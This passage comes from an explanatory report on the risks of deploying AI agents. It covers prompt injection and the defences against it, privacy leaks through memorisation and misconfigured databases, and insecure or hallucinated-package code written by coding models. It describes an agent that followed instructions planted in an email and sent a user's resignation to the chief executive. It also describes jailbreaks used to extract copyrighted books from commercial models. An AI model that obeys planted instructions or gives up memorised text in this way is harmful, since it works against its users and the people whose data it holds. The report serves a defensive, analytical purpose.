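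In one demonstration, the attacker put an email in a user's inbox with instructions to write a resignation letter. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. Some other attacks steered the agent through tens or hundreds of steps.

OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the successful attacks and released the new version to all Atlas users. The post gives no success rates from before or after the training, so readers can't tell how much safer the agent became. OpenAI also compares prompt injection to online scams and says it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

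### Defences and their costs

Training models to resist prompt injection is the least intrusive defence for users, who don't have to approve anything or give up any features. It has also worked well lately. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate was 8.5% against OpenAI's newest model, down from 27.0% against the previous generation. But training doesn't guarantee that a model will resist attacks nobody has tried yet.

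Filters look for planted instructions before the model acts on them. Against the stronger coding attacker, they cut the success rate per attempt on Fable 5.1 from 57% to 13%. In a test where the model operated a computer through its screen, 2 of 2,800 attempts succeeded with or without filters. Filters also block some harmless text, and each one requires extra computation.

Willison distrusts products advertised as catching 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security. If a filter has an independent 5% chance of missing each attack, an attacker needs only 14 attempts for a better than even chance of getting at least one past it. The model might still ignore an attack that gets through, so a filter is more useful in front of a well-trained model than on its own.

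A safeguard against one kind of misuse may also make a product easier to attack in another way. When one of Anthropic's filters flags a request to Fable 5.1 as possible hacking, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead. In the test with the stronger coding attacker and no injection filters, this happened to about 64% of requests, including every one on which an attack succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 requests itself. However, the two groups of requests may have differed in other ways, and switching models made no difference on Gray Swan's benchmark.

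Anthropic's coding product now filters incoming content and also checks the actions the model requests. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to get past both defenses. If each misses 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, both will miss 1% of attacks. But an attack that closely resembles a normal request might get past both.

Requiring human approval lets a person stop a model's request before it takes effect. Atlas asks the user to confirm certain actions, such as purchases and emails. A user would surely stop a resignation letter addressed to the chief executive, but might well approve an invoice in which an attacker had changed two digits of the bank account number. Each confirmation also takes time, and somebody who sees fifty a day will probably stop reading them.

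Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage even when the model follows an attacker's instructions. OpenAI advises people to use Atlas logged out when a task doesn't require an account, and to give it narrow tasks instead of asking it to review their emails and do whatever is necessary. These restrictions also limit what the agent can do. For example, a logged-out agent can compare prices but can't check an order.

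The strictest designs prevent untrusted text from choosing actions. In one version, the software decides the steps from the user's request alone, before any outside content is read. A second model then reads that content, but it has no tools and can only supply values for those steps. The shop could have such a model read reviews and return a score from 1 to 5 for comfort. A malicious review could still produce a false score, but it couldn't make the agent send an email. An agent like this can't handle a task whose next step depends on what it reads, such as dealing with whatever a supplier's email asks for. Willison considers one such design, CaMeL, promising, but notes that an application's developers have to build it in. It doesn't help users who connect tools from different companies themselves.

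A deployer can choose among these defences based on the worst an agent could do. Willison (2026) accepted in June that training now makes attacks much harder. He still advised against any system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts don't rule out success by a more sophisticated attacker. By that standard, the furniture shop could let its assistant read reviews and issue up to £20 of store credit, which the shop can cancel the next day, but shouldn't let it email customer records, which the shop can't get back.

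## Privacy leakage

The furniture shop can also leak customer records without prompt injection. The model might repeat something it memorised from its training data, a search might fetch a file the user has no right to see, or a badly configured database might expose every conversation. Of these main routes, only memorisation is a fault of the model itself.

| Route | What goes in | What comes out | Who is harmed | Where the fault lies |
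|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised training data | A question or the start of a passage | Training text, word for word | The person it describes, or the copyright owner | The model |
| Retrieval that ignores access rights | An employee's ordinary question | A summary of a file that employee may not see | Whoever the file is about | The search software or its permissions |
| One user's data shown to another | An ordinary visit | Someone else's conversation or details | The other user | The software that keeps users apart |
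| Exposed conversations | A request to an unprotected database, or a web search | Stored chats | The app's users | Configuration, or a confusing sharing option |
| Staff use of outside tools | Confidential text in a prompt | A useful answer, while another company keeps a copy | The employer and its customers | An employee's decision |

### How a model memorises text

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, to make each next token in a passage a little more probable. If the same passage appears in a thousand documents, training makes about a thousand such adjustments for it. The model is therefore more likely to store repeated passages in a form it can reproduce.

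Unusual passages are at risk for a different reason, which is that a model can learn to predict them only by memorizing them. It can predict most of "thank you for your order, which will arrive on Tuesday" from the many similar sentences in its training data, but no general pattern predicts the digits of a customer's phone number. A model usually can't reproduce a number that appears only once, as with the birthdays that models invent. The riskiest text is an unusual string that appears many times, such as a phone number in an email signature repeated in every reply of a long thread.

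Language models can reproduce training text even when it is rare. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of training passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses that appeared in only one training document. The same group later found that larger models memorise more. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Carlini and others extracted training text from ChatGPT despite its safeguards against this.

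*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test for memorisation. Researchers take 100 consecutive tokens from a known training document, give the model the first 50, and count a success if it writes the other 50 exactly. A match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Even if a model that had never seen the passage could guess each token correctly half the time, it would get all 50 right with a probability of 0.5⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion.

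A failed test is much weaker evidence that the model has memorised nothing. Chat products are trained to answer users instead of continuing their text, so they may have memorised a passage that this test doesn't reveal. Exact matching is also too strict for long texts. A model that gets each token right 99% of the time has about a 60% chance of writing 50 tokens without an error, but only about one chance in 23,000 of writing 1,000.

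### The 2026 book study

Ahmed and colleagues therefore used a looser measure when they tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave a model the opening words of a book and compared what it wrote with the original. They counted only nearly identical stretches of at least 100 words, in the right order. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

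| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers need a jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | Yes |

GPT-4.1 took about 20 times as many jailbreak attempts as Claude and refused to continue after the first chapter.

The researchers decline to rank the companies by these figures because they used different settings for each model and reported the run that recovered the most. Most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, even though the researchers mainly chose books that an open model was already known to have memorised heavily. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced almost the whole text of four books, two of them still in copyright.

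All four models are now old. When the researchers' 90-day notice to the companies ended in December 2025, the method still worked on some of the systems.

The study is better evidence about copyright than about privacy, because a famous novel may appear in the training data in many copies and countless quotations, while a customer's address may appear once. Two models needed no jailbreak, and that weakness in the safeguards probably extends to private data. The results could also matter to copyright owners in court. According to Ahmed and colleagues, judges in two US cases noted that the authors who sued had no compelling evidence of substantial extraction. A German court has ruled that both text stored in a model and the model's output can infringe copyright, but the ruling is under appeal.

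A model can also reveal private information without quoting it. In membership inference, someone estimates whether a particular text was in the training data. If a clinic trained a model on letters to its patients, evidence that the training data included a letter to a particular person would suggest that this person was a patient.

### Why deletion is hard

An employee can remove a customer's address from a database by deleting a row, but a model has no such row. Each training passage slightly adjusts a huge number of weights, and later passages adjust the same weights again, so nobody can identify the weights that hold one address.

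The surest remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the record, which is extremely expensive for a leading model. A cheaper approach, machine unlearning, trains the existing model further so that it stops producing the record. It is hard to prove that this worked, because a model might never produce the address in testing and still produce it in response to a question nobody thought to try. If people can download the model, its maker can't recall the copies they have already downloaded.

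The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand deletion of their data, with some exceptions. If the furniture shop had trained a model on old customer chats, one such demand could force it to retrain the model. If the assistant looks up customers in a database instead, the shop can delete the customer's record, along with any passages, vectors or saved notes made from it. Retrieval is usually safer for personal data, provided the search returns only what the user is allowed to see.

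### Files the user should not see

The program that indexes a company's documents often runs under an account that can read all of them. Suppose the shop indexes its staff files this way, and a warehouse worker asks the assistant about sick pay. The search might return a colleague's medical certificate, and the model might summarise it. The search software has to check what the employee may read before it puts anything in the context window. Telling the model to keep the certificate secret is a poor substitute, because the model already has it and could still reveal it.

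Microsoft had a related failure in January 2026. Companies can label emails confidential and set rules to stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from using them. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that the assistant summarised labelled emails in users' Sent and Drafts folders anyway. The cause was an ordinary software fault, which Microsoft called a "code issue". The company identified the bug on 21 January and has since deployed a fix.

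The consequences seem to have been limited. According to the technology news site DIGIT, Microsoft said the bug gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. An employee could therefore get a summary of her own confidential email, but not of one that only a colleague could open. The web portal GMX reports that the National Health Service in England appeared to be among the affected organisations, and that the health service said no patient information had been exposed.

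The bug could still cause harm. A law firm may have promised a client that no AI system would process certain letters, and relied on the labels to keep that promise. If Copilot processed the letters, the firm would have broken its promise even if no outsider saw them.

### Other people's conversations

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other users' conversations, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. OpenAI traced it to a bug in an open-source library. Websites had this kind of fault long before language models existed. For example, an online shop that mixes up two visitors' sessions can show one of them the other's orders.

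Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list "cross-user memory contamination", a newer kind of failure, among the vulnerabilities of assistants that keep notes between conversations. If a furniture shop's assistant saved a note about one customer's divorce under another customer's account, it might mention the divorce when the second customer next asked about a sofa.

A mix-up like this typically reveals a little data to each user it affects, whereas an open database can reveal everything to anyone who finds it. Chat & Ask AI is a phone app that passes questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, a security researcher was able to access 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. The files contained complete chat histories, including requests for help with suicide notes. The app's makers had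 misconfigured Google Firebase, a service that stores data for apps, and an outsider could easily register as an authorised user. The three model companies' systems did not cause the leak.

Counts of the exposure differ. OECD's *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users* (2026), an AI-generated summary, gives 406 million records from 18 million users. A record may not be the same as a message, and neither total measures how many people were harmed. The researcher analysed a sample of 60,000 users. It is unclear whether anyone malicious accessed the data before the researcher did.

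The OECD summary also reports that the security group CovertLabs found leaks in 196 of 198 iPhone apps, most of them AI-powered. This rate can't be generalized to all AI apps unless CovertLabs chose the apps without looking for weak ones.

Malwarebytes' *When AI chatbots leak and how it happens* (2025) describes a similar lapse that came to light that year, in which Vyro AI, a maker of image and chatbot apps, left a database server unprotected. People had downloaded the company's apps more than 150 million times, but that figure doesn't measure how many people's data was on the server.

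Conversations can also leak through a feature that works as designed. In the summer of 2025, Google search results included personal ChatGPT conversations whose owners had shared them by link and ticked a box that let search engines find them. The users had agreed to this, at least formally, but many had probably meant to show the conversation to one friend. OpenAI withdrew the option afterwards.

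### Confidential text in outside tools

Employees can leak confidential material by pasting it into a tool their employer hasn't approved. Samsung banned staff from using generative AI tools in 2023 after it found that employees had uploaded sensitive internal code to ChatGPT.

Suppose a manager at the furniture shop pastes 500 customer complaints, with names and addresses, into a free chatbot and asks for the main themes. A company with which the shop has no contract now has a copy of the complaints, even if no stranger ever reads them. Depending on its terms, the company may keep the text for years or use it to train a model.

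In a regulated business, sending text to an outside model service may be a violation in itself. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, gives the example of a service that conflicts with patients' consent or with rules on where their data must stay. This applies to official projects as well as to employees acting on their own.

If the manager had picked an app like Chat & Ask AI, the complaints would have been in the open database with everyone else's messages. The shop might never find out, since its records would show at most that somebody had visited a website. A ban on such apps is hard to enforce on employees' own phones. Providing an approved tool, with a contract that limits storage and forbids training on the data, probably works better because staff have less reason to use other apps.

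### What a leak costs

Suppose an open database contained chats with 20,000 of the shop's customers. Even before anyone complained, the shop would have to pay specialists to find out how long the database was open and who read it. Under the GDPR, the shop normally has 72 hours after learning of the breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to customers is high, it must tell them too.

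Leaked chats are harder to assess than ordinary customer records. A table of orders has a column for addresses, so the shop knows at once what it has lost. Customers can write anything in a chat, so somebody has to search all the conversations to learn who mentioned an illness or typed in a card number.

The regulator may then impose a fine. Under the GDPR, the upper limit for failing to report a breach is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Both limits double for violating the law's basic principles. Actual fines can be far smaller. *Italy fines Wind Tre €1.7m over breaches that exposed 365,000 customers* (Rijo, 2026) describes a recent case that didn't involve language models. The fine on Wind Tre, a telephone company, came to about €4.66 per customer exposed, and the attackers had obtained payment data for 41,359 of them. At that rate, the furniture shop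 would pay about €93,000, but regulators don't set fines per person. They also consider how serious the breach was, how careless the company had been and what it did afterwards.

Customers can also sue. The GDPR allows compensation for distress as well as lost money, but a claimant has to show some damage, not just that the company broke the rules. If all 20,000 customers received €100 each, the shop would owe €2 million, more than 20 times the fine in this example. Far fewer would normally claim, so the cost depends heavily on whether somebody organises a group action.

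A regulator can also order a company to stop using data. Garante Privacy (2026), Italy's data protection authority, reports that in early 2025 it restricted the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot from processing Italian users' data. An order like this could force a deployer to replace its model at short notice, even if the deployer had leaked no data.

### The annulled fine on OpenAI

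In November 2024 the Italian data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million, partly over the ChatGPT fault of March 2023, but the fine no longer stands. According to Tribunale di Roma (2026), the judgment on OpenAI's challenge, the authority alleged that OpenAI had not notified it of the breach and had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training on personal data before it began. The authority also alleged that OpenAI's privacy policy was inadequate, that it had no system for checking users' ages, and that it had not run an information campaign the authority had ordered.

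Only one of these allegations, the failure to notify, concerned the breach itself, so the €15 million is a poor guide to the cost of a leak.

The Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled it on 18 March 2026. Under the GDPR, a company based in one EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator, even when its conduct affects people in others. The Irish regulator formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, after the Italian authority had opened its case but before it imposed the fine. The Rome court held that the Italian authority should have handed the case to the Irish regulator at that point. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

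Lawyers disagree about what happens next. The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026). *Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis on the European Law Blog, casts doubt on whether it can, because OpenAI had no Irish base when it launched ChatGPT. If that is right, there may be no European regulator able to penalise what the company did then. The objection is serious, because the court removed Italy's power to act without explaining how Ireland had acquired it.

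Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) noted in March that the Italian authority could still appeal. There appears to be no public report that it has. For now OpenAI owes nothing under the decision, though it has had to pay for more than a year of litigation.

In July 2026 the Italian authority fined another AI company, the American operator of Character.AI, €158,000, according to Radiocor's wire story *AI*. Character.AI is a service for chatting with invented characters. The failings included poor privacy information and weak age checks, but no leak. The Wind Tre case did not involve AI, but it is therefore a better guide than either AI fine for an insurer estimating the fine for exposed chats.

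### Filtering, access control and short retention

Before training, a developer can reduce what the model memorises by filtering out personal details and removing duplicate passages, but some details will get through. If the shop's old chats contain 50,000 phone numbers and the filter removes 99% of them, 500 remain. Another filter can check the model's answers and block text that looks like a card number or matches a known book. But the data stays in the model, and a persistent user may find a way around this filter.

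Access control works well for retrieved documents because ordinary software can enforce it before the model reads anything. It can't protect memorised data in the same way. Every user gets answers from the same weights, so the shop can't give its manager access to one part of the model's memory and its customers access to another. The model may also reveal anything in its instructions, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise developers to treat those instructions as recoverable and keep secrets out of them.

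Short retention limits the size of a leak, though it doesn't prevent one. If the shop has 1,000 conversations a day and deletes each after 30 days, an open database exposes 30,000 conversations. If it keeps them for three years, the database exposes about 1.1 million. The limit has to cover every copy, including the logs. Zhou counts keeping sensitive prompts or answers in logs beyond the permitted period as a privacy failure in itself. A court order may also override a promise to delete. In 2025, a US court hearing copyright claims against OpenAI made the company keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, and the obligation lasted for months.

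Deleting logs early also destroys evidence. Suppose the shop's assistant starts giving out other customers' addresses, and the shop notices only after 60 days. If it keeps logs for only 30 days, it can no longer work out whose addresses the assistant gave out in the first month, so it may have to notify every customer.

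## Insecure code

The furniture shop's customer records can also leak through its website if a model wrote some of the site's code and introduced a vulnerability. The shop may not notice for years, because the site works normally unless someone exploits the vulnerability.

### Two queries that both work

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant for a search box that finds furniture by the designer's surname. The model could write the database query in either of these ways, where `name` is whatever the visitor typed:

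```
Unsafe:  db.execute("SELECT * FROM products WHERE designer = '" + name + "'")
Safe:    db.execute("SELECT * FROM products WHERE designer = ?", [name])
```

Both queries find Smith's chairs when a visitor types Smith, but the first fails on O'Brien because the database interprets the apostrophe as the end of the name and the remaining letters as part of the command. An attacker can use the same flaw to add a valid command, such as one that reads the customer table. This is SQL injection, which the safe form prevents with a prepared statement.

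Models write unsafe code partly because they learn from flawed examples. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) argues that public code contains far more queries built by joining text than safe ones, and that models reproduce what they have seen most often. Programmers also seldom mention security in their requests. Jens Wessling, Veracode's technology chief, warns in Help Net Security's *AI can write your code* that programmers who specify only what a program should do leave the security decisions to the model. A test that searches for Smith passes with both the safe and the unsafe query, whether the shop's programmer runs it or an AI company uses it to reward a model in training.

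More functional testing doesn't help much with security. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe how the model Kimi-K3 rebuilt a service that imports YAML files. It wrote 207 lines, checked them with 33 tests of its own and fixed a bug it found. The code then passed all 14 of the researchers' functional tests but failed all four security tests. Kimi-K3 had used the default YAML reader, which lets an uploaded file determine what kinds of object the program creates, and an attacker can exploit this. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted version of the same reader and passed both sets of tests.

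Coding agents also copy flaws from the code around them. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested five leading models on 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects. Each task had two versions, one where similar code elsewhere in the project was mostly safe and one where it was mostly unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the flaw 91% of the time when the similar code was mostly safe and 42% of the time when it was mostly unsafe. The average drop across the five models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, was 35 percentage points. The drop was only about 3 points when the flawed code belonged to separate applications that the new code didn't depend on.

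Agents copied more of the flaws when they were told to follow the project's existing style. Warning them not to bring in bugs from existing code narrowed the gap in the C and C++ projects but didn't close it. If the shop's old website builds its queries by joining text, an agent that extends the site may well do the same.

### Veracode's 80 tasks

The most widely quoted figures come from Veracode, which has given models the same 80 short tasks since 2025. There are five tasks for each combination of four programming languages and four types of flaw. The model completes a function from a comment describing what it should do, and Veracode's own scanner checks the result for the flaw. By spring 2026 the company had tested more than 150 models and reported that 55% of results were secure. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), published that summer, gave 56%, almost the same as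 the first report a year earlier.

None of the four types of flaw is anywhere near that average:

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Secure results, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | The program protects data with a method that attackers can break | 87% |
| SQL injection | The database runs text that a visitor typed | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | A page runs a script that a stranger typed into it | 15% |
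| Log injection | A visitor's text creates false entries in the program's records | 12% |

Models therefore usually write the safe version of the designer search. They do badly when safety depends on tracking text a user enters through the program to the page or log where it ends up.

The headline figure of 56% is also hard to reconcile with the other results. Each flaw has the same number of tasks, so the four rates in the table should average 56%, but they average 49%. Veracode also reports 53% for large models and 51% for medium and small ones, which are both too low to average 56%. The headline figure may cover only the 11 models on the summer leaderboard. *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (Underhill, 2026) reports that six of them scored between 50% and 53%, two scored 62%, and GPT-5.5 led with 68%, which fits an average of about 56%.

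Veracode sells scanners, so it benefits from the conclusion that AI-written code needs scanning. It also used its own scanner to judge the code. A scanner can flag a short function that would be safe in a program that cleans the text elsewhere, and this matters most for the two flaws with the worst results. The average also depends on which flaws were tested, and would be 62% for the three other than log injection. The tests are good evidence that models handle some flaws much worse than others, but the 44% figure doesn't measure how much of all AI-written code is unsafe.

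### Tests that attack the program

In 2021 Hammond Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot coding scenarios in which a known security flaw was likely, and about 40% of its completions were vulnerable. Later tests run the finished program and attack it. One of these, *BaxBench*, has 392 tasks in which a model builds the server side of a web application. Attacks succeeded on around half of the programs that otherwise worked correctly, according to the review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026).

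*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses SusVibes, a set of 186 feature requests in real projects. An agent built on Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working code for 57% of the requests and secure code for 11.8%. Adding vulnerability hints to the requests did not solve the problem.

In a newer and broader test, Wu and colleagues took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code around each one, and had agents rewrite it from a description that didn't mention security. They made three versions of each case, removing a function, a whole file or a larger part of the project, for a total of 450 tasks. Six leading agents produced working code for 74% to 91% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that was both working and secure, at 25.1%. The *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* from Endor Labs, a security vendor, has a similar top score of 24%, for GPT-5.5 in April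 2026.

The researchers then reran four of the models with one extra sentence asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Working and secure, no reminder | Working and secure, with reminder | Working code that was still vulnerable, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | 47% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | 56% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | 59% |
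| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | 73% |

For three of the four models, the sentence greatly increased the share of secure code with almost no loss of working code, so there seems to be little reason for a programmer to leave it out. But about half or more of the working code was still vulnerable.

The reminder helped least with flaws that depend on an unstated rule, such as which data a reply may reveal. A model can add a missing length check without any information about the business, but someone has to specify that the shop's order page must leave out staff notes about difficult customers. A specific instruction would probably help more with such flaws than a general one.

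These scores shouldn't be applied to ordinary code, because Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured hard cases with long repairs in large projects, and every task concerns a place where a vulnerability had already occurred. However, the tests check for known attacks, so code that passes could still have other flaws. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and was also one of the models tested, though it ranked in the middle.

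### Is human-written code safer?

A failure rate for AI-written code means little unless we know what people would have written instead. Neither SusVibes nor the test by Wu and colleagues allows this comparison, because both are built from flaws that programmers introduced. In the newer test, the original code behind every task would fail the security tests.

The best comparison from real projects mildly favours coding agents over people. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) searched 8,933 GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to a project) for suspicious patterns, and found at least one in 2.9% of those by agents and 4.6% of those by people. However, a suspicious pattern isn't a confirmed vulnerability, and this kind of search misses flaws that depend on context. People may also have given agents easier tasks. The data end in July 2025, several generations of models ago.

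In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) compared human and AI code on the same tasks by having models rewrite 787,562 human functions from their descriptions. A scanner found more security problems, and more severe ones, in the AI versions in Python and Java, but in C the human versions had more of the severe memory errors. The comparison is limited because most of the models were old and they saw only a short description of each function, not the rest of the project.

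The measured rate of leaked credentials in AI-assisted code depends on what researchers count. A credential is a password or key that lets a program log in to another service, and anyone who finds one in published code can use it. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) reports figures from GitGuardian, which sells tools that search for such leaks. In 2025, 3.2% of public commits (saved changes to code) that credited Claude Code as co-author leaked a credential, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. Kraishan found apparent credentials in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of human ones, but the rate for Claude Code was 3.3%.

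Commit size probably explains much of Claude Code's result. In *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026), the median Claude Code commit changed 60 lines and the median human commit changed 21. If a commit has three times as many lines but is only twice as likely to contain a key, it may have fewer keys per line.

For a deployer, the total number of flaws can matter more than the rate. If agents let the shop's programmers write three times as much code with 40% fewer flaws per line, the shop still ends up with 1.8 times as many flaws (3 × 0.6). Overconfidence can make this worse. In a user study that *Beyond Passing Tests* describes, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe it was secure. Kraishan reports that another user study reached a partly conflicting conclusion.

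### Vulnerabilities traced to AI-written code

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* is a public tracker of vulnerabilities that AI-written code introduced. Its developers start from the fix for a published vulnerability, find the change that introduced the faulty lines, and look for an AI tool's signature on that change. They then use a language model to assess whether the change caused the flaw. Between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, they found 78 such vulnerabilities, 43 of them of high or critical severity.

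InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* puts the monthly count at 6 for January 2026, 15 for February and at least 35 for March. The use of coding agents was also growing, so the increase doesn't show that their code was getting worse.

The 78 came from 46,831 published notices, or about 0.2%. The researchers could trace a repair for only 24% of the notices, and many AI tools leave no signature, so 0.2% is not the share of vulnerabilities that AI caused. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, calls the count a lower bound in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. Zhao gives the example of OpenClaw, which appears to be largely AI-written and has more than 300 security notices. The team could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 of them.

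### Packages that do not exist

Programmers often install packages, which are ready-made code from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes hallucinate a package and recommend it. Trying to install it usually fails, but anyone with an email address can register an unused name. In an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting, an attacker can collect names that models tend to invent and publish malicious packages under them. A programmer who follows the model's suggestion then installs the attacker's code.

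In a study published in 2025, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues measured how often 16 models named packages that did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the test on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and found rates of 3.6% to 5.0%. The open model among them, DeepSeek V3.2, was no worse than the others, but the lowest rate was about the same as the lowest in 2024.

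The models often invent the same package names. Churilov found 104 names that all five models produced, so one malicious package could reach users of several providers. Outsiders cannot register some of these names because an organisation controls them or the registry prohibits them.

Attackers don't seem to be exploiting this on a large scale. Of the 2,282 invented names, 25 became real packages within about six months. One contained malware, and some of the others may belong to researchers who registered the names to protect them. Churilov's list of the shared names was accidentally public for most of that time, with no detectable effect on registrations. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously belonged to malware.

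Churilov's tests didn't let the models search the package registries. An agent that checks whether a package exists should recommend fewer nonexistent ones, but a malicious package will pass this check once an attacker has registered the invented name. A company would be safer with a list of approved packages, though programmers would have to wait whenever they needed a new one.

### Models that find and repair flaws

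The same models are also very good at finding vulnerabilities. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Even specialists underestimated the total, as APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) relayed a July forecast of roughly 66,000.

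This rise isn't evidence that AI is writing worse code, because a vulnerability enters the count when somebody reports it, and a flaw that a model finds today may be twenty years old. Finding it improves security if developers fix it before an attacker exploits it.

According to Clubic, attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities, and this share has hardly changed. If the number of recorded vulnerabilities doubles and the share stays the same, the number that attackers exploit doubles too, from at most 700 to about 1,400.

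Fixing a flaw takes longer than finding one, because someone has to confirm the report, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and publish it, and then every user has to install it. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations a model with strong hacking abilities so that they can secure their software. Infosecurity Magazine described VulnCheck's review of the company's public ledger in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to software maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. VulnCheck was critical of the project, and maintainers may not have had time to act on some of the reports.

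AI agents also help with security repairs. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, found 448 reviewed security notices on GitHub that linked to a change crediting an AI agent, most often Claude. The credit shows that an agent took part, but not how much of the repair it wrote or how well the repair worked. These notices didn't get through GitHub's review any faster than others from the same months.

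A programmer can ask an agent to review new code before anyone uses it. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to look for bugs in vulnerable code the agents had just written, the agents found the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. The test included only vulnerable code, so it doesn't show how often agents would raise false alarms about safe code. A different model might also catch what the first one missed. In the test by Wu and colleagues, at least one of the six models produced secure code for 44% of the tasks, compared with 25% for the best single model.

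Formal verification gives a much stronger guarantee than review. A formal proof covers every input within its stated limits, rather than only the inputs selected for a test, and a program checks each step. Such proofs used to take years, and the one for seL4, a small operating system core, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs that made the property false.

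A proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. One of the 123 proofs rules out crashes from memory errors in certain test programs, for inputs up to a set size. A similar proof for the furniture shop's order page wouldn't prevent the page from showing one customer's order to another. To prove that this can't happen, someone would first have to state precisely who may see which orders, and requests to coding agents usually leave out such rules.

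### From a flaw to a claim

If the assistant writes the unsafe designer search in March 2026, the shop's own scanner might find the flaw the next day, and fixing it would take a programmer an hour. Otherwise the flaw could remain until an attacker finds it, perhaps in 2028, and uses it to copy the customer table. The shop would then pay for investigators and customer notices, and some customers might claim compensation. Veracode cites Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, in which software vulnerabilities were the most common entry point, at 31%. That figure covers all software, whether written by people or AI.

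The 1.4% exploitation rate can't be used to estimate the shop's risk, because the public registers mainly list flaws in software that many organisations use. Nobody is likely to record a flaw in a single shop's search box. Such a flaw attracts fewer attackers, but also fewer researchers who might report it first.

Leaked credentials can remain usable for years. GitGuardian (2026) retested credentials it had found valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026. A key that an agent publishes today could therefore cause a breach four years from now. For an insurer, a low number of claims so far is weak evidence that code is safe when companies have only recently begun to produce it in large amounts.

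After a breach, the shop may want to show that a coding tool wrote the faulty line. This is easy if the commit credits the tool, but the credit is optional. Horikawa and colleagues note that Claude Code lets users replace its signature with any text, Cursor lets them turn its signature off, and Copilot's default in one popular editor changed in three consecutive releases.

Without a signature, a commit's style is poor evidence that an agent wrote it. Horikawa and colleagues removed the signatures from commits and trained programs to recognise the agents' work. About 6% of the commits in their test came from agents. The best detector was wrong about two thirds of the commits it flagged as agents' work. The detectors relied mostly on the length of the commit message and the size of the change, and much less on the code itself, so they could easily mistake a programmer who writes long messages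 for Claude.

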